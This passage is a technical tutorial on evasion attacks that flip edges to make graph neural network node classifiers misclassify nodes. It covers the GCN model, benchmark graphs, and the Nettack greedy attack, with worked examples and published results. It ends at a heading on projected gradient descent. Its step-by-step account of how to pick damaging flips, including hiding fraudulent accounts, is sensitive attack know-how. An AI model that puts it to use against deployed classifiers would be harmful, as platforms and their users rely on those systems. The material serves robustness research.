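# Edge-flipping evasion attacks on graph neural network node classifiers

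## Node classification on graphs and what an attacker can change

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. Its most common task is node classification, in which the model receives one large graph and the classes of a few nodes, and predicts the classes of the others. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) gives as examples the role of a protein in an interaction network, the type of a customer in an online shop and the topic of a scientific paper.

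Graph neural networks classify a node using its surroundings as well as the node itself. This usually makes them more accurate, but it also lets an attacker influence their predictions by changing the graph. A spammer can add false friendships to a social network. A fraudster can hijack some accounts and manipulate them so that the model misjudges an account the fraudster does not control. Neither has to change the model. An edge flip adds an edge between two unconnected nodes or deletes an existing edge, and the attacker tries to find a few flips that make a trained model misclassify nodes.

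In 2018, it was an open question whether this would work. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that predictions based on many nodes at once might be harder to change, but also that one manipulated node might cause the model to misclassify many others.

### A citation network as two tables

Cora-ML, a standard test case for node classification, is a network of 2,810 machine-learning papers. Each paper is a node, and each citation between two papers is an edge. Each node has 2,879 features, one per word, set to 1 if the word occurs in the paper's abstract and 0 if not. The label is the paper's topic, one of seven, including neural networks, theory and probabilistic models. An experimenter gives the model the topics of perhaps 20 papers per class, and the model predicts the rest.

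Two matrices contain all the data except the labels. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with $A_{uv}=1$ if papers $u$ and $v$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Experimenters usually ignore the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and a column for every word. The degree $d_v$ of node $v$ is its number of edges, which equals the sum of its row in $A$.

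The links help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. A paper with an ambiguous abstract is much easier to classify if the model can see that four of its five neighbours use the vocabulary of Bayesian inference. A false link to a paper on another topic therefore gives the model misleading evidence.

### The graph convolutional network

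Most attacks have as their victim, or at least their starting point, the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers, the usual depth, it computes

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(1)}\right)W^{(2)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

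The identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that a paper's own words enter its average. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds the degree of each node, counting the self-loop, so its entry for node $v$ is $d_v+1$. Multiplying by $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ on both sides scales down each edge according to the degrees of its two ends. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$. $W^{(1)}$ condenses the word columns into a smaller set of hidden features, and $W^{(2)}$ converts those into one score per class. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and row $v$ of $Z$ holds the class probabilities for node $v$. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, summed over the labelled nodes.

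The effect of $\hat A$ is easier to follow one node at a time. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, write the averaging step at the start of each layer as

$$\bar h_v=\frac{1}{d_v+1}\,h_v+\sum_{u\,\text{linked to}\,v}\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\;h_u ,$$

where $h_v$ is the current vector of node $v$, at first simply its word list. Suppose a paper has two links. Its own vector enters with weight 1/3, and a neighbour with three links enters with weight $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 4}$, about 0.29. Now an attacker adds a third link. The paper's own weight falls to 1/4 and the old neighbour's to 0.25. If the new neighbour previously had a single link, it comes in at 0.29, more than the paper's own words. If it previously had 99, it comes in at 0.05. So one flip does two things: it brings in a foreign vector and it dilutes all the vectors that were there before.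 How much it does depends on the degrees at both ends. A target with fifty links would hardly notice one more.

Graph neural networks get much of their accuracy from the edges, which an attacker can corrupt. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that ignores the edges reaches 56% accuracy, while a two-layer GCN reaches 80%.

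The formula also limits where an attacker can usefully act. In the first layer, each node takes in the words of its neighbours. In the second, the target takes in its neighbours' hidden vectors, which by then contain the words of the neighbours' neighbours. ReLU acts on each number separately and moves nothing between nodes, so features travel at most two steps, or hops. Row $v$ of $\hat A^2$ is accordingly zero for every node more than two hops from $v$. The nodes and edges that can affect a prediction form its receptive field, and in a GCN with $k$ layers, features reach the target from at most $k$ hops away. Two hops leave out most of Cora-ML, where the average shortest path between papers is 5.27 hops (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018, *Predict then Propagate*).

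The weight of a node two hops from the target depends on that node's degree, so adding an edge between it and a paper three hops away still shifts the target's prediction slightly. The two-hop limit also applies to the graph after the flips, so an attacker who links the target to a distant paper brings that paper and all its neighbours into the receptive field.

Four other architectures recur in the experiments. The graph attention network (GAT), from *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), replaces the fixed degree weights with weights that a small trained function computes from the features of the two linked nodes, so two neighbours of the same degree can get very different weights. GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), combines the vectors of a fixed-size random sample of each node's neighbours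 and appends the result to the node's own vector. APPNP, from Klicpera and colleagues, first computes class scores from each node's own features, then spreads them along the edges by personalized PageRank, a random walk with a fixed chance of jumping back to its start at every step. This lets it reach beyond two hops without extra weights. SGC, from Wu and colleagues, drops the ReLU between the layers, so the weight matrices merge into one and the model becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$. Nettack, the first published attack of this kind, searches for its flips on the same linear form.

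### The attack as a constrained search

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, state the attacker's problem in one line. In slightly adapted notation it is

$$\max_{\tilde A}\;\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde A-A\|_0\le\Delta .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the trained model, and its weights $\theta$ stay fixed after training. $\tilde A$ is the altered adjacency matrix. The loss $\mathcal L$ grows as the predictions get worse. $\|\tilde A-A\|_0$ is the number of flips, and $\Delta$ is the budget. In an undirected graph, a flip changes two entries, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$, which are usually counted as one flip. Some attacks also allow feature flips, which change single binary entries of $X$. Zügner and colleagues count both kinds of flip toward the same budget.

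Depending on the study, $\Delta$ is a fixed count, a share of all edges in the graph, or a share of the target's degree. In Cora-ML, for example, a budget of 1% of all edges allows 79 flips, while a budget of half the target's degree allows three flips for a paper with six links.

The natural measure of an attack's progress on a single target is the classification margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If the model gives a paper on neural networks a probability of 0.6 for its true topic and 0.3 for theory, the margin is 0.3. An attack that changes these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.45 lowers the margin to −0.05, so the model now misclassifies the paper. Some works compute the margin from probabilities, and others from their logarithms or from the raw scores before softmax. The sign is the same in each case, but the sizes are not comparable.

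Accuracy is a poor objective for the search because it changes only when a node's margin crosses zero. Shrinking the margin from 0.3 to 0.01, for example, leaves accuracy unchanged. Attackers therefore optimize a smoother surrogate loss, such as the cross-entropy or a function of the margin.

The harder obstacle is that the search is discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount, using the gradient (the rate at which the loss responds to tiny changes in the input) to choose the direction. But a citation is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot add a fraction of one. The gradient with respect to an entry of $A$ describes the effect of a tiny fraction of an edge, and the effect of the whole edge may be quite different.

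Trying every combination of flips is also infeasible. An undirected graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that an attacker could flip. Cora-ML has 3,946,645 such pairs, of which only 7,981 are existing edges, so about 99.8% of the possible flips are additions. Testing every single flip is slow but feasible. Two flips already allow about 8 trillion combinations, and five allow about $8\times10^{30}$. Restricting the attacker to pairs that include the target node cuts the candidates to $n-1$, here 2,809, but five flips still allow more than $10^{15}$ combinations. Every practical attack is therefore an approximation, and attacks differ mainly in how they avoid this enumeration.

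An approximate search can miss a damaging set of flips. As Geisler and colleagues point out, the accuracy that remains after such an attack is therefore only an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst possible attack. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction.

### When, where and with what knowledge

The problem above is an evasion attack, in which the graph changes after training and the weights do not. In a poisoning attack, the graph changes first and the model then trains on the altered version. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) covers both with a single formula, in which the only difference is whether the weights minimize the training loss on the original graph or on the altered one. Poisoning is considerably harder computationally because each candidate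 graph implies its own set of trained weights, so the attacker faces one optimization problem nested inside another.

A local, or targeted, attack aims at one node, with a budget of edge flips for that node alone. A global attack aims to lower accuracy over many nodes with one shared budget, so the attacker must also choose which nodes to target. Flips are wasted if they target a node that the model already misclassifies, or if they reduce a large margin without bringing it below zero.

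Local attacks also differ in which nodes the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own edges or features. In an influencer attack, the attacker changes only the edges or features of other nodes, and the effect must reach the target through the averaging. The fraudster with hijacked accounts is in this position. A strict influencer attack does not change edges between controlled nodes and the target, because those edges also belong to the target. Influencer attacks have no counterpart for image classifiers at test time, because changing the prediction for an image requires changing that image.

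Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim model, its weights and the data, and can compute gradients through the model. A black-box attacker, as Sun and colleagues use the term, can only submit queries and observe the answers. An attacker who has the graph and the available labels but no access to the model falls between the two. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model and attack that, hoping the flips also work on the victim. Sun and colleagues call this "grey-box", their term for any partial knowledge, but these terms are used loosely, so it is safer to check what a given experiment assumes. Geisler and colleagues defend assuming white-box access, which may seem far-fetched for a real intruder, on the grounds that someone who wants to know how fragile a model is should test it against the strongest attacker available.

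Experiments also differ in whether the model has access to the test nodes during training. In transductive evaluation, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges, but not their labels. Kipf and Welling use this setup on their citation networks, training with 20 labels per class and the feature vectors of all papers. In inductive evaluation, the test nodes, or an entire test graph, are introduced only after training. Hamilton and colleagues, for example, train on some protein-interaction graphs and test on others.

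Inductive evaluation fits evasion attacks well because an already trained model receives new data that someone has tampered with. The transductive setting fits less well. Zügner and colleagues argue that fixed weights are unrealistic there, because whoever runs the model would retrain it on the current graph. Many evasion experiments still use the transductive setting, and the choice of setting affects how strong an attack appears.

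### The benchmark graphs

Seven graphs account for most of the experiments. The counts for Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs come from Zügner and colleagues, who keep only the largest connected component, the biggest set of nodes in which a path joins every pair. The other four rows come from *Beyond Real-world Benchmark Datasets* (2022). The mean degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

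| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | What the nodes and edges are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | papers, citations |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | papers, citations |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | political blogs, links |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 | papers, citations |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.8 | computer science papers, citations |
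| Products | 2,449,029 | 61,859,140 | 50.5 | Amazon products, joint purchases |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 1,615,685,872 | 29.1 | papers, citations |

Datasets with the same or similar names can differ. Cora, which the GCN and GAT papers use, has 2,708 papers and a vocabulary of 1,433 words, and is a different graph from Cora-ML. Citeseer has 3,327 nodes when experimenters keep the whole graph, as Geisler and colleagues do. Edge counts for the same graph also differ by a few percent between papers. These differences don't change any conclusion by themselves, but two accuracies reported "on Citeseer" may come from different graphs.

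The small graphs have known faults. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020), which supplies the three largest graphs in the table, cites an analysis in which 42% of Cora's nodes leak information between features and labels and 1% are duplicates. For Citeseer, the figures are 62% and 5%. It also says that different graph neural networks perform almost identically on these datasets and that many real applications involve more than a million nodes. The small graphs are still in use. *GNN-as-Judge* (2026) evaluates on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed as well as ogbn-arxiv, and cuts Products down to 54,025 nodes to save computation.

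Differences in degree matter as much to an attack as differences in size. A budget of half the target's degree is about two flips for an average paper in Citeseer and about 25 for an average item in Products. The number of candidate flips grows with the square of the number of nodes. ogbn-arxiv has some 14 billion pairs and Papers100M about $6\times10^{15}$, so a method that stores a number for every pair runs out of memory on graphs far smaller than the largest ones. The features also differ. Each paper in ogbn-arxiv has 128 numbers derived from word embeddings (vectors that represent the meanings of words), as *Are Graph Transformers Necessary?* (2025) describes, instead of a list of ones and zeros. An attacker can flip edges in this graph as in the small ones, but can't flip binary features, because no feature marks the presence of a single word.

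## Nettack: greedy search on a linearized graph network

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, is a local attack, meaning that each search concerns a single target node. Testing every combination of flips is infeasible, so Nettack searches on a simplified stand-in for the victim model and chooses flips one at a time, always taking the one that does the most damage at that step.

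Nettack was the starting point for this kind of attack, and researchers still compare newer attacks with it. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-tested seven attacks on three citation graphs. With budgets of two to five flips, Nettack was the strongest attack on undefended models in 36 of 48 comparisons.

### The surrogate model

Zügner and colleagues aim to solve a poisoning problem, but to avoid training a new network for every candidate change, they train a surrogate model once on the clean graph and keep its weights fixed during the search. The search is therefore an evasion attack on the surrogate, and only experiments can show whether its flips also fool a real victim model.

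The surrogate is the two-layer GCN without its ReLU, which gives it the same linear form as SGC:

$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\hat A X W^{(1)}W^{(2)}\right)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A^2XW\right).$$

For Cora-ML, the merged matrix $W=W^{(1)}W^{(2)}$ has 2,879 rows, one per word, and seven columns, one per topic. Each entry is how much one word adds to one topic's score.

The softmax can go as well. The logarithm of a class probability is the score of that class minus a normalizing term, and this term is the same for every class. It cancels when the attacker compares two classes. This leaves the surrogate loss for target $v$:

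$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\,[\hat A^2XW]_{vc}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v\,c_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{old}}$ is the class the attacker wants the model to stop predicting, normally the true one. The loss is the negative classification margin of the raw scores, so the surrogate misclassifies the target when the loss is positive.

Suppose $c$ is the strongest competing class. Each node $u$ then has a single number, $r_u=[XW]_{uc}-[XW]_{u\,c_{\text{old}}}$, which measures how far its own words favour the competing class over the old one. The loss is a weighted sum of these numbers:

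$$\mathcal L_s=\sum_u[\hat A^2]_{vu}\,r_u .$$

An edge flip changes only the weights $[\hat A^2]_{vu}$, and a feature flip changes only the numbers $r_u$. With the ReLU, the effects of edges and features could not be separated this way, and the attacker would have to rerun the network for every candidate flip.

### A worked example

Take a target $v$ with two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, which have no other links. All three nodes have $r=-1$, so their words favour the true class. To compute the weights, write $\tilde a_{uk}=1$ if $u$ and $k$ are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Let $\tilde d_k$ be the degree of $k$ plus one for its self-loop. Then

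$$[\hat A^2]_{vu}=\frac{S_{vu}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_u}},\qquad S_{vu}=\sum_k\frac{\tilde a_{vk}\,\tilde a_{ku}}{\tilde d_k}.$$

The sum runs over all two-step walks from $v$ to $u$, where $k$ is the middle node and staying in place counts as a step. In this graph, $\tilde d_v=3$ and $\tilde d_a=\tilde d_b=2$. The target's own weight is $\frac13\left(\frac13+\frac12+\frac12\right)\approx0.444$, and each neighbour's weight is $\frac1{\sqrt6}\left(\frac13+\frac12\right)\approx0.340$. The loss is therefore $-(0.444+0.340+0.340)$, or about −1.12, and the surrogate classifies $v$ correctly.

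We compare three flips the attacker could make: deleting the edge between $v$ and $a$, linking $v$ to an isolated node with $r=+4$, and linking $v$ to a node with $r=+4$ that already has six neighbours with $r=0$.

| Flip | Weight of $v$ | Weight of $a$ | Weight of $b$ | Weight of new neighbour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.340 | 0.340 | – | −1.12 |
| Delete $v$–$a$ | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | – | −1.00 |
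| Link $v$ to isolated node, $r=+4$ | 0.438 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.265 | +0.09 |
| Link $v$ to node with six neighbours, $r=+4$ | 0.344 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.066 | −0.61 |

The deletion achieves little because most of the weight that $a$ loses goes to $v$ and $b$, which favour the same class. Linking $v$ to the isolated node changes the prediction with a single flip. The better-connected node has the same words, but its weight is a quarter as large because the normalization divides by its degree. Its six neighbours also enter the receptive field, although they contribute nothing here. Attacks therefore tend to choose poorly connected nodes of another class.

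The example also shows why Nettack computes the effect of each whole edge instead of relying on gradients. As the link to the isolated node grows from weight zero, the loss at first rises by about 3.47 per unit of edge weight. Extrapolating linearly to a full edge predicts a loss of about +2.34, but the true value is +0.09. The prediction is too high because the new edge also raises the degrees at both ends, which reduces the weights. For the deletion, the same method predicts −1.11 instead of −1.00.

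In this small graph, the gradient still ranks the three flips correctly. On real data, Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with actual changes in loss and found cases where even the signs disagreed, so a flip that looked harmful would have helped the victim.

### Choosing one flip at a time

Nettack repeats this comparison for every change that the attacker is allowed to make:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and compute $XW$ once.
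2. List the allowed edge flips and feature flips. Each edge must have at least one end among the nodes that the attacker controls, and each changed feature must belong to one of them.
3. Compute the surrogate loss that would follow from each change on its own.
4. Make the change with the highest resulting loss and update the graph.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then give the altered graph to the victim.

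In a direct attack on Cora-ML, one round covers up to 2,809 edges and 2,879 words.

The attacker has to recompute the losses in every round because flips interact. In the example, deleting the edge between $v$ and $a$ raises the loss by only 0.12 at first. Once $v$ is linked to the isolated node, the same deletion raises the loss by 0.48, from +0.09 to +0.58, because part of $a$'s weight then shifts to the false neighbour. Adding a second isolated node with $r=+4$ would be better still, raising the loss to +0.89. Greedy search accounts for earlier flips but does not look ahead, so it can miss two flips that are harmful together if neither looks promising alone.

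#### Updating the weights in constant time

Recomputing $\hat A^2$ from scratch for each of several thousand candidates would be slow. But flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only the degrees of $m$ and $n$ and the link between them. In the sum $S_{vu}$, this affects only the terms in which $m$ or $n$ is the middle node. Collected into one line, the update that Zügner and colleagues derive is

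$$S'_{vu}=S_{vu}-\sum_{k\in\{m,n\}}\frac{\tilde a_{vk}\,\tilde a_{ku}}{\tilde d_k}+\sum_{k\in\{m,n\}}\frac{\tilde a'_{vk}\,\tilde a'_{ku}}{\tilde d'_k},$$

where the primes mark values after the flip. Dividing by the new value of $\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_u}$ gives the new weight. The calculation involves two old terms and two new ones however large the graph is, so it takes constant time for each entry of $\hat A^2$.

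The link from $v$ to the isolated node illustrates the procedure. Before the flip, $S_{vv}=\frac13+\frac12+\frac12=\frac43$. The attacker replaces the term $\frac13$ for $v$ itself with $\frac14$, because $\tilde d_v$ is now 4, and adds $\frac12$ for the path through the new neighbour. The result is $\frac74$, and dividing by 4 gives 0.438, as in the table.

#### Feature flips

Feature flips are easier to score. With the competing class $c$ held fixed, the surrogate loss is linear in $X$, and its gradient is

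$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_s}{\partial X_{ui}}=[\hat A^2]_{vu}\,\big(W_{ic}-W_{i\,c_{\text{old}}}\big).$$

The first factor is the influence of node $u$ on the target, and the second is how strongly word $i$ favours the competing class. The linearized network is linear in the word features, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a feature from 0 to 1 or back. This is not true for edges, because flipping an edge also changes the degrees in the denominators.

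Suppose a word's weight in the example is 2 higher for the competing class. Adding the word to the target's own abstract raises the loss by $0.444\times2\approx0.89$, to −0.24. Adding it to the abstract of $a$ raises the loss by 0.68, to −0.44, but this is not possible in a direct attack, where the attacker controls only $v$. If a change helps a third class overtake $c$, the real loss is higher than the formula predicts, because the loss always uses the strongest competitor.

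#### Running time

Zügner and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\big(\Delta\cdot|\mathcal A|\cdot(N\cdot T+D)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the budget, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of nodes that the attacker controls, $N$ the number of nodes in the graph, $T$ the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and $D$ the number of features. In each round, each controlled node has up to $N$ possible partners, and scoring one partner means updating the weights in the two-hop neighbourhood. Each feature takes constant time.

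Nettack is fast on small graphs, but its running time rises steeply with graph size. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, timed a version that flips only edges. A direct attack took an average of 0.7 seconds per target on Citeseer and 39.5 seconds on PubMed, which has nine times as many nodes. Influencer attacks took about three times as long. Nettack failed on a Reddit graph with 232,965 nodes and a mean degree of about 100 because it needed too much time and memory.

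Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, needed nine hours to run Nettack on a set of targets in a Facebook graph and could not run it on their other three graphs. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a faster successor, Fasttack, builds on a statistical analysis of the flips Nettack chooses. It ranks candidate flips by their impact and takes the top ones. The extended journal version of the Nettack paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), also looks for patterns in the flips, as a first step towards detecting attacks.

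### Keeping the changes inconspicuous

Changes within a small budget can still look unnatural, so Zügner and colleagues add two limits. The first keeps the degree distribution, or how common each number of links is among the nodes, nearly unchanged. Nettack fits power laws to the degrees before and after a candidate flip and measures how much better two separate laws fit than a single shared one. It permits the flip only if this test statistic stays below 0.004, a strict threshold that 95% of pairs of samples from the same power law would exceed. Zügner and colleagues later found a sign error in the test's formula and corrected it in the paper and code in December 2021, so experiments with the older code probably applied a slightly different limit.

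The second limit lets the attacker delete any word from an abstract but add only words that fit those already there. A word's fit is the probability of reaching it by picking a random word from the abstract and then a random word that occurs with it somewhere in the data. This probability must be more than half the highest value that any word could have. With this limit, the words Zügner and colleagues saw Nettack add most often to papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Without it, they included "efforts" and "david", which would look odd in such an abstract.

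### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They trained the surrogate on the labels of 10% of the nodes and used another 10% to decide when to stop training, leaving 80% unlabelled. They repeated this with five random splits. From the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they chose 40 targets per split: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random.

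There is some doubt about the first graph, Cora-ML. The paper lists 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, but the conference slides by Zügner and colleagues list 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, which are the figures Li and colleagues give for the largest connected component of Cora, a different graph with a similar name.

The first experiment measured how much Nettack damaged the surrogate itself. When Nettack could change both edges and words, it needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify the target. Edge flips were more effective than feature flips. Based on the loss formula, this is probably because a feature flip adds or removes one word, while a new edge brings in all the words of another paper.

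For attacks on other models, Zügner and colleagues set the budget to the target's degree plus 2, because nodes with many links are harder to attack. If a paper has six links, the attacker can make eight changes. This budget is generous, since the attacker can give the target more false neighbours than it has real ones.

#### Fixed weights and retraining

Only one of the 2018 comparisons tests evasion on a real victim model. Zügner and colleagues attacked a GCN and plotted each target's margin with the trained weights fixed and again after retraining on the altered graph. Direct attacks were extremely successful with fixed weights, and the GCN still misclassified almost every target after retraining. Influencer attacks were weaker but had some effect in both settings. The comparison gives no percentages for the fixed model, and all the later results, including the main table, come from retrained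 models.

In tests by Ngo and colleagues, retraining a GCN on the altered graph did not reduce the damage, even though retraining lets the model adjust to the changes. They allowed one edge flip per target and measured how often the GCN then misclassified the target.

| Graph | Misclassified, fixed GCN | Misclassified, retrained GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| Citeseer | 28.1% | 36.4% |
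| PubMed | 33.7% | 34.1% |

Averaged over these graphs and four types of victim model, the rate was 27.8% with fixed weights and 32.5% after retraining. Part of this gap may come from retraining itself rather than the flips. Ngo and colleagues choose targets that the original model classifies correctly, some with margins close to zero, and a newly trained model can misclassify these even on an unchanged graph. The two settings are close enough that the 2018 results after retraining are a reasonable, though indirect, guide to evasion.

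#### Results on three models

Besides the GCN, the main experiment includes Column Network and DeepWalk as victims. Column Network, like the GCN, combines information from neighbouring nodes. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and learns a vector for each node, treating the walks as sentences and the nodes as words. Logistic regression then predicts each node's class from its vector. DeepWalk ignores node features, so Nettack could attack it only through edges.

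The comparison also includes two simpler direct attacks. The gradient attack uses the gradient of the loss to choose which edges to flip. The random attack links the target to random nodes of other classes. The table lists the share of targets that each model still classified correctly after retraining.

| Graph | Victim | No attack | Nettack, direct | Gradient, direct | Random, direct | Nettack, influencer |
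|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90% | 1% | 3% | 61% | 67% |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 82% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 84% | 2% | 10% | 46% | 59% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88% | 2% | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 71% | 20% | 23% | 52% | 54% |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 76% | 1% | 5% | 38% | 48% |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 93% | 6% | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
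| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 92% | 6% | 37% | 30% | 91% |

The table corrects the paper's no-attack values for Column Network and DeepWalk, which are swapped relative to the poster by Zügner and colleagues. Their slides agree with the poster, giving DeepWalk 83.8% on Cora-ML. The poster's order also makes more sense for PolBlogs, because the paper's order would mean that DeepWalk's accuracy there rises from 63% to 91% under an influencer attack.

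Even without an attack, every victim model misclassifies some targets, because the targets were chosen using the surrogate's predictions. The GCN misclassifies 10% of them on the clean Cora-ML graph.

Direct attacks with Nettack leave only 1% of the GCN's predictions correct on Cora-ML, 2% on Citeseer and 6% on PolBlogs. Adding random links to other classes, with the same budget, leaves 61% correct on Cora-ML, so the choice of nodes matters a great deal. Exact scoring matters less on the citation graphs, where the gradient attack leaves 3% correct on Cora-ML and 7% on Citeseer. On PolBlogs, however, the gradient attack leaves 41% correct and is weaker than random links.

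The flips also work on DeepWalk, which shares no layers with the surrogate. Column Network is more robust. Its accuracy on PolBlogs falls by only 16 percentage points, but it was already low before the attack.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with some changes. They chose 1,000 targets at random, whether or not a model classified them correctly, allowed only edge flips, and set the budget for each target to its degree. They too retrained the victim models, including the linear SGC.

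| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN after Nettack | SGC, no attack | SGC after Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 6.0% | 71.8% | 3.7% |
| Cora | 83.5% | 2.4% | 83.1% | 1.0% |
| PubMed | 86.5% | 3.4% | 84.2% | 2.0% |

Nettack's success in 2018 therefore did not depend on feature flips or on the selection of 40 targets. The results for the two models differ by at most 2.3 percentage points after the attack, so leaving out the ReLU weakens the attack only slightly when the victim is a GCN.

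#### Degree and homophily

Zügner and colleagues also grouped the targets by degree.

| Target's degree | Correct, no attack | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6–10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21–100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Over 100 | 100% | 5.0% |

Well-connected nodes appear only slightly more robust, but the attacker's budget grows with the target's degree. The attacker can make seven changes for a target with five links and 102 for one with 100 links. The table therefore shows that Nettack succeeds at almost any degree if the attacker can make enough changes, not that a handful of flips would make the model misclassify a well-connected node.

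With small budgets, high-degree nodes are much safer. Ngo and colleagues averaged seven attacks on undefended, retrained models and found a misclassification rate of only 5% to 28% for targets chosen for their high degree. They note that the 2018 selection of 40 targets became standard and can leave out well-connected nodes, which makes attacks look stronger.

Wang and Gong's results are consistent with this. They used Nettack to hide simulated fraudulent accounts in a Facebook graph, which had the highest mean degree of their four graphs. Flipping up to 20 edges per account raised the share of targets that a GCN misclassified from 5% to 64%, a large effect but well short of the 2018 results.

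Nettack also depends on homophily. Ngo and colleagues tested it on two graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. With a single flip, Nettack made a GCN with fixed weights misclassify 1.9% of the targets on Squirrel and 3.1% on Chameleon. FGA, a gradient-based attack, reached 62.4% on both graphs with the same budget. The graphs are therefore easy to attack, and Nettack's low rates are due to its search.

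#### Influencer attacks

For influencer attacks, Zügner and colleagues let Nettack control five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. The GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and 62% on Citeseer after these attacks, compared with 1% and 2% after direct attacks.

The worked example shows why an indirect attack is weaker. If the attacker controls only $a$ and links it to the isolated node with $r=+4$, the false node is two steps from the target and its weight is 0.136 instead of 0.265. The loss rises from −1.12 to only −0.41, so the surrogate still classifies $v$ correctly. A direct link to the same node raised the loss to +0.09.

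Influencer attacks have little effect on PolBlogs. The GCN falls from 93% to 86%, and the other two models lose one percentage point each. This is likely because the mean degree is 27, so the five controlled nodes are only a small part of what the target averages over.

An attacker who controls more of the neighbourhood can do more damage. When Li and colleagues gave Nettack control of all the target's neighbours, the GCN's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 39.2% on Citeseer and from 83.5% to 56.4% on Cora, but only from 86.5% to 72.0% on PubMed.

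#### Attacks with partial knowledge

In the experiments so far, the attacker knows the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also restricted Nettack to the part of the Cora graph nearest to each target, in steps from 10% of the graph up to all of it. They trained the surrogate and searched for flips on this part alone, then copied the flips into the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

Direct attacks lowered the margin substantially even when the attacker knew only 10% of the graph, although they needed fewer changes when the attacker knew the whole graph. Influencer attacks succeeded only when the attacker knew 75% of the graph, and they needed more changes than direct attacks.

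The attacker in this experiment knows the most useful 10% of the graph. In Cora-ML this is 281 papers, chosen outwards from the target's direct neighbours, so for most targets it should include the entire two-hop receptive field. The attacker mainly lacks labels for training the surrogate and distant papers that could serve as false neighbours. The experiment does not cover the harder case of an attacker who knows a random 10% of the graph, and who would therefore miss most of the target's real neighbours and be unable to compute the weights in $\hat A^2$ correctly.

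## Projected gradient descent over a relaxed adjacency matrix

Nettack can score every candidate flip exactly because its surrogate is linear and it attacks one node at a time. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a whole graph, on a GCN that keeps its ReLU, has millions of candidates and cannot score them this way. Instead, the attacker can use one backward pass through the model, the same calculation used in training, to get a gradient for every pair of nodes at once. But each gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an edge, and the attacker can only add or remove whole edges. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore allows fractional edges during the search and converts the result back into an ordinary graph at the end.

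### Flipping the edge with the largest gradient

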